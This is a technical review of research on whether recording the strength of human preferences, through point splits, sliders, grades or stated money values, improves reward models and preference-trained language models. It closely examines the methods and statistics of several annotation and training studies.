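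Liu and colleagues calculated how many of an annotator's judgments an ideal expert would need to check to tell careful from less careful work with reasonable reliability. On three of the four preference datasets they used, the number was between 100 and 500. For someone who makes 1,000 judgments a week, that could mean checking a few hundred every week, and a company with that much expert time might as well have the experts do the annotation. The fourth dataset needed far fewer checks because the better response was usually obvious.

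They propose showing annotators some pairs twice instead of comparing their answers with an expert's. If a careful annotator gives the same answer 95% of the time, someone who is careful on 80% of pairs would do so 86% of the time. That difference is much easier to detect than the one in the previous example, where the same two annotators would agree with the expert 58% and 56% of the time.

An annotator can pass this consistency check without reading the responses, by always picking the longer one. Careful annotators also change their minds about close pairs, which makes them less consistent, and Liu and colleagues assume a rate for this instead of measuring it.

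Liu and colleagues compare two ways to use the results to set pay. A bonus scheme pays a fixed extra amount to annotators whose consistency passes a threshold, while a linear scheme pays more for every matching answer. Both do worse than an ideal contract based on perfect knowledge of the annotator's care. With four times as many repeated pairs, the linear scheme's shortfall drops to about a quarter, but the bonus scheme's drops only to slightly less than half. A careful annotator can narrowly miss a bonus through bad luck, and people who dislike risk want higher pay to accept that chance. They prove that no other scheme closes the gap faster than the linear one. These results come from theory and simulation and assume that annotators can adjust their effort smoothly. In earlier work that allowed only a few fixed levels of effort, bonuses did best.

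The analysis covers only pairwise choices, and applying it to points would need care. An annotator who split every pair 50–50 would be consistent, and so would one who always gave the longer response 60 points. If pay depended on repeating exact numbers, even conscientious annotators would have a reason to use only a few splits they could remember, and the developer would lose the fine distinctions that points are supposed to capture.

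## Whether strength of preference improves the trained model

Asking annotators to allocate points is worthwhile only if it leads to a better language model. To test this directly, researchers would have annotators judge the same responses by constant-sum allocation and by pairwise comparison, then train a model on each set of judgments. Searches of preprints for constant-sum judgments, dividing points and cardinal feedback found no published trial of this kind, though they could have missed one described as using a slider or a budget. The closest evidence concerns other ways of recording strength of preference: sliders, grades, sums of money, and agreement among several annotators.

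### Teaching a robot with a slider

A slider between two options is a constant-sum pair without the numbers, since moving it towards one option moves it away from the other. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) had people use a slider to teach a robot how to serve a drink. People watched videos of the robot taking two different routes and moved the slider towards the one they preferred. The slider had 21 positions, the same as the number of ways to divide 20 points between two items. For comparison, people also answered some questions by picking one route or "about equal".

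The method assumes that the slider's position, from −1 to 1, follows the difference reading:

slider position = (rA − rB) / c, up to a limit of 1 in either direction

Here c is the score gap at which a person pushes the slider all the way. If A scores 2 more than B, someone with a c of 4 moves the slider to 0.5, equivalent to a 75–25 split. Someone with a c of 2.5 moves it to 0.8, or 90–10. These two people differ only in how far they move the slider for a given score gap, and the method estimates each person's c along with their preferences.

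A choice of A shows only that the gap is positive, whereas a slider at 0.5 shows that it is half of c. Wilde and colleagues prove that if people answer without error, the robot's worst possible mistake is never larger after slider answers than after choices on the same questions. In simulated driving tests with small errors, sliders brought the learned preferences closer to the true ones. After 20 well-chosen questions, the similarity was 0.86 with sliders and 0.77 with choices, where 1 is perfect. The routes improved much less, from 97% of the best possible reward with choices to 100% with sliders, because roughly correct preferences usually led to a good route.

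The results with people were similar. In two studies with 18 and 14 participants, each person answered ten questions per method. Training on slider answers gave significantly better predictions of how the same person would answer new questions. In the main analysis, those new questions also used the slider, but an appendix adds a test with a mixture of formats. People's ratings of the route the robot had learned did not differ significantly between the two formats. They found choosing slightly easier than using the slider, and they didn't find the slider more expressive.

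People were also much less precise than the simulation assumed. Based on pilot trials, Wilde and colleagues set the typical error in slider positions at 0.35, compared with 0.1 in the simulation. With an error that large, someone who leans 60–40 towards A would put the slider on B's side about a quarter of the time. The researchers acknowledge that the high figure may mean their model of how people answer is wrong.

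Serving a drink is also an easy case for this kind of feedback. The preferences involved only five features of the route, so a few precise answers could reveal much of what a person wanted, and each robot had to suit only the person who trained it. A reward model for language has to learn far more complicated preferences from many annotators who use the scale differently. Wilde and colleagues suggest extending the slider to more options, for example by letting people compare three routes by picking a point inside a triangle. That would be constant-sum allocation over a set, and they leave open whether people could do it reliably.

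### Grades for responses that already had ratings

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) ran what they describe as the first head-to-head test of reward models trained on ratings and on comparisons of the same responses. Annotators gave each response in a pair its HelpSteer2 ratings, then marked one as slightly better, better or much better than the other. Usually three to five people judged each pair. The researchers dropped pairs on which annotators disagreed widely or had no clear overall preference, which left 7,118 pairs.

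Three losses were tried for the comparisons. The plain Bradley-Terry loss ignores the grade m (1, 2 or 3), which records how much better annotators found the winner. The margin loss subtracts m from the score gap before calculating the loss, so the loss for a "much better" pair (m = 3) is low only if the winner is well ahead. The scaled loss multiplies the plain loss by m. Suppose annotators call response A much better than B, and the reward model scores A 1 point higher. The plain loss is 0.31, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. The margin loss penalises this correct ranking more than the plain loss would penalise scoring A 1 point below B (1.31).

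The table shows scores on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. The last column is for reward models trained first on the helpfulness ratings and then on the comparisons.

| Training data | From scratch | After training on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | – |
| Comparisons, plain loss | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Comparisons, margin loss | 91.5 | 93.0 |
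| Comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Models trained on ratings and on comparisons did about equally well, as long as the comparisons used the scaled loss. When models were trained from scratch, the same preference grades improved results by 1.2 points with the scaled loss but gave no improvement with the margin loss. A trial of constant-sum allocation that tested only one loss could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about whether the allocated points help.

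A gain of about one point is also small enough to treat with caution. The researchers saved several versions of each reward model during training and reported the one with the best RewardBench score. This favours lucky results, though for every method.

The scaled loss in effect counts one "much better" as three votes. In the Pell Grant example, the vote against including the information would change from 80–20 to 80–60, so the minority with strong views would still lose, but by less. If annotators are unanimous about both a trivial improvement and a vital one, the weights don't separate the two, because the loss keeps falling as the gap widens in each case. The weights matter when the reward model can't fit every judgment.

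The benefit disappeared when Wang and colleagues trained language models directly on the comparisons. On Arena-Hard, which uses an AI judge to score answers to 500 difficult prompts, models trained with direct preference optimization scored 52.8 with the plain loss, 52.6 with the margin loss and 52.9 with the scaled loss. The margin of error was nearly 3 points, and all three did slightly worse than the model they started from. Reinforcement learning with the best reward model reached 58.6 with one algorithm and 85.0 with another. The algorithm mattered far more than using grades, at least in 2024. The researchers didn't test whether grades helped under reinforcement learning, where the sizes of the gaps should matter most.

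Collecting comparisons directly made a clearer difference than recording their strength. A model trained on comparisons derived from the ratings scored only 47.7 on Arena-Hard. One reason is that equal ratings can hide a preference. In 45.5% of pairs with the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one response. Constant-sum allocation would record such preferences, because annotators see both responses when they divide the points.

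### What an improvement is worth in money

Three grades are a coarse measure of importance. Whitfill and Slocum asked for sums of money instead, and released the dataset, CardinalPrefs. Five annotators judged more than 25,000 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. For each pair, they picked the better response and typed the most they would happily pay to get it instead of the worse one. One annotator put the value at 6.34 when the better response explained common data structures and the worse one was only a spreadsheet error message. Another pair, with two adequate explanations of the term "nuclear family", got 0.13.

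The annotators named amounts but did not actually pay them. The researchers cite experiments in which stated and real payments were not very different, but those experiments concerned ordinary goods. Annotators estimated that naming an amount took 6 to 10% longer than just choosing. If that is right, the amounts need only be as useful as 6 to 10% more data to justify the extra time.

The amounts in CardinalPrefs were probably open-ended, so it does not appear to be the missing trial of constant-sum allocation. A figure caption in the paper describes the amounts as coming from one fixed budget across all prompts. But the appendix's account of the instructions mentions no budget, only the maximum an annotator would pay for each improvement, and the conclusion lists fixed budgets as future work.

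The researchers proposed dividing each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation, so that nobody counts for more just by naming larger sums. This is somewhat like giving everyone the same budget afterwards, but it can't reproduce the trade-off that a real budget forces on annotators.

#### Choosing between two models

The most persuasive experiment used two models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for an annotator to judge each model as a whole. For each prompt, annotators said which response they preferred and by how much, and then they said which model they preferred overall. The researchers optimised a mixture of the two models, once using the choices and once using the amounts, and checked which model got more weight.

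Suppose one model has one improvement worth 6, and the other has two improvements worth 1 each. Counting choices favours the second model by two wins to one, while adding up the amounts favours the first by 6 to 2. Across 401 cases, training on amounts favoured the annotator's preferred model 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for training on choices.

The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. Amounts were right in 44 of these and choices in 16. These add up to more than 48 because either answer counted as right when the annotator had no preference, which implies 12 ties. In the other 36 cases, only the amounts were right in 32 and only the choices in 4. This is a large difference, and it comes from real people, whose answers are noisy.

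Still, the design of the test favoured amounts. The same annotators supplied the amounts and the overall verdicts, and with three prompts they could have reached a verdict by adding up the amounts they had just typed. The researchers also piloted several versions of the set-up and expanded this one after it gave promising results, so the true advantage is probably smaller. They did not test graded comparisons. In the invented example, grades of 3, 1 and 1 would also have picked the right model, so the experiment supports recording strength of preference but does not show that a precise number is needed.

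#### Training on simulated labels

A larger experiment replaced the annotators with a reward model, which scored pairs of responses from UltraFeedback. The researchers used the scores to train two versions of a language model with 7 billion parameters. One version learned from the exact gap between the two scores, and the other learned only from which score was higher. The version trained on gaps achieved a 50% higher average reward, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than the other did after 14,000.

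This shows that the training method can use accurate strengths, but gives little evidence about whether people can supply them. A reward model produced the labels, so they had no human noise, and the same model scored the final responses. Training on the gaps between its scores therefore meant training on the quantity that the test measured. Simulated labels can understate human noise, as in the robot study, where real people's slider positions were several times noisier than the simulated ones.

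#### Training on the real amounts

The advantage mostly shrank with the human labels from CardinalPrefs. The table compares the results of direct preference optimization on choices with those of the equivalent method for amounts.

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated value | 52.8% | 56.7% |
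| Same, weighted by importance according to an AI judge | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, differences of substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Plain accuracy was almost the same for both methods and barely better than guessing. In the next four rows, training on amounts lost some accuracy on style and gained some on substance, as one would hope from Whitfill and Slocum's theorem. The row weighted by stated value is weak evidence, because it measures what one of the two methods trained the model to do. The AI judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is a more independent check, and it showed a gain of 3 points. The style figures may rest on as few as nine pairs, since they equal two thirds and five ninths.

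The paper reports almost 55% more wins on Arena-Hard, or roughly 30 wins instead of 19 on 500 prompts. By a simple calculation, two equally good models would differ by at least this much by chance about one time in eight. Scores on tests of knowledge and truthfulness rose or fell by less than half a point, as one would expect from training that mainly changes priorities.

These results also depend heavily on τ, which sets how tightly training holds the language model to its starting point.

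| τ | Plain accuracy, choices | Plain accuracy, amounts | Weighted by stated value, choices | Weighted by stated value, amounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.0% | 65.0% | 47.2% | 75.6% |
| 0.1 | 51.1% | 51.6% | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| 0.25 | 34.0% | 34.0% | 22.8% | 28.2% |

Whitfill and Slocum take this as a sign of robustness, since amounts never did worse than choices. But at a setting of 0.25, both methods were far below chance, which suggests a problem with the training or the measurement. At 0.01, amounts had a very large advantage. Because changing the setting has such large effects, it is hard to know how much to trust the modest differences at 0.1, the setting used for the main results.

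The lower error on unseen amounts is also weak evidence because only one of the models had trained on this kind of label, although the researchers did rescale the amounts to have the same spread as Bradley-Terry scores. A better measure would be the correlation between the sizes of the predicted and true gaps, which Kaufmann and colleagues propose. It doesn't depend on the unit or on whether the model picked the right winner. In their simulations, it was typically about 0.5 for ordinary Bradley-Terry training, so training on amounts would have to raise it above that to show a benefit.

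### Strength from one annotator or from four

The method that Kaufmann and colleagues propose, ResponseRank, takes a more cautious approach to numbers. It uses reported strengths only to rank comparisons from strongest to weakest, and trains the reward model to give stronger preferences wider gaps. For two comparisons, with a gap of s₁ between the responses in the stronger one and s₂ in the weaker one, the loss is

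loss = −log[exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1)] − log[exp(s₂) / (exp(s₂) + 1)]

If s₁ is 2 and s₂ is 1, the loss is 0.72. If the gaps are swapped, so that s₁ is 1 and s₂ is 2, the loss is 1.53, even though the reward model still picks both winners correctly. With a single comparison, the formula becomes the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

This would suit constant-sum pairs well. A 90–10 split is stronger than a 70–30 split whether the developer reads the points as differences or as ratios, so the developer wouldn't have to choose. Ranking each annotator's comparisons separately would also remove the effect of slope, because an annotator who spreads points widely still puts the splits in the same order. However, ranking would discard the size of each split, and annotators would still have to use points consistently enough across prompts to get the order right.

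Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on human judgments from MultiPref, where four annotators compared each pair of responses and said whether their preference was clear or slight. They trained each reward model on one annotator's choice per pair, plus some indication of how strong the preference was. They repeated the training 30 times for each source of strength information and scored the results on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench.

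| Source of strength | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary pairwise training) | 52.6% |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6% |
| The annotator's own "clear" or "slight" | 53.2% |
| Time taken to answer | 47.2% |
| Random order | 47.7% |

Agreement among annotators added 3.0 points, while strength reported by the individual annotator added 0.6, which was not statistically significant. The 0.6-point gain is more relevant to constant-sum allocation, which also relies on one person's report of strength.

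Allocating points might work better than a two-step grade because finer splits would leave fewer ties. ResponseRank can only rank comparisons that have different strengths, and because "slight" was more common than "clear", a third of the comparisons had no partner and contributed nothing extra. But finer distinctions would help only if they were accurate. Ranking comparisons in random order made the reward model 4.9 points worse than using no strengths at all, and longer rankings increased the damage. Training with the agreement signal, which was otherwise useful, also did worse than ordinary training when the researchers shuffled half of the signal's values.

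The success of agreement also supports cardinal feedback less than it appears to. The measure counts a slight preference as half a clear one, so it already includes the stated strengths, averaged over four people. Averaging removes much of the noise but requires four judgments per pair. Training with agreement matched the final score of ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs, but it needed nearly three times as many judgments.

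Another of their tests comes close to the simplest way of using constant-sum pairs. They turned the four judgments into a target probability and trained on it with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. If two annotators clearly prefer A, one slightly prefers A and one slightly prefers B, the target is 75% for A, just as it would be for a 75–25 split under the ratio reading. One version raised the RewardBench 2 score by 0.5 points and another lowered it by 0.4, and neither change was significant. So even strengths averaged over four people didn't help much when treated as shares of points, although the same information helped when the method used only the order of the strengths.

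Training length mattered as much as preference strength on some tests. On held-out MultiPref pairs, ordinary pairwise training reached 74.2% accuracy after two passes through the data, but only 70.9% after three. Training with stated strengths reached 73.9% after three passes. Part of the apparent benefit of strength could therefore come from preventing the reward model from overfitting, which a developer can also do by stopping training earlier.

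The researchers left reinforcement learning on language models for future work but tried it on simulated robots and cars, using exact preference strengths. In a task where a car merges onto a motorway, the two kinds of reward model ranked pairs almost equally well (84.3% with strengths and 84.5% without), but the driver trained with strengths earned a slightly higher reward (12.1 against 11.6). One would expect this if the size of the gap between two options matters as well as their order. However, with five runs per condition, most differences were within the margin of error, and on one walking task the final result was worse with strengths.

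### Importance or reliability

Strength of preference might help by showing which improvements matter most, as Whitfill and Slocum intend, or which judgments to trust. Wang and colleagues suggest the second as a side benefit of their scaled loss. Annotators make more mistakes when they see only a slight difference, so giving those judgments less weight also reduces the effect of their mistakes.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want language models to use what they remember about a user, supports this somewhat. Ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. Their "slightly better" judgments were so inconsistent about which response was better that the researchers used only the "much better" ones to test models. Ten people is a very small sample, but the finding fits the weak results from stated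 strength in MultiPref. If slight preferences often reverse within days, training a reward model on the difference between 55–45 and 60–40 is unlikely to improve it much.

If reliability is the main benefit, developers can get most of it from the grades they already collect. Grades are less suited to showing how important an improvement is. With grades of 1, 2 and 3, correcting a dangerous drug dose can count for at most three times as much as correcting a spelling mistake, however much data developers collect. Annotators could express the full difference they see by giving amounts of money or by dividing points among improvements to several prompts.
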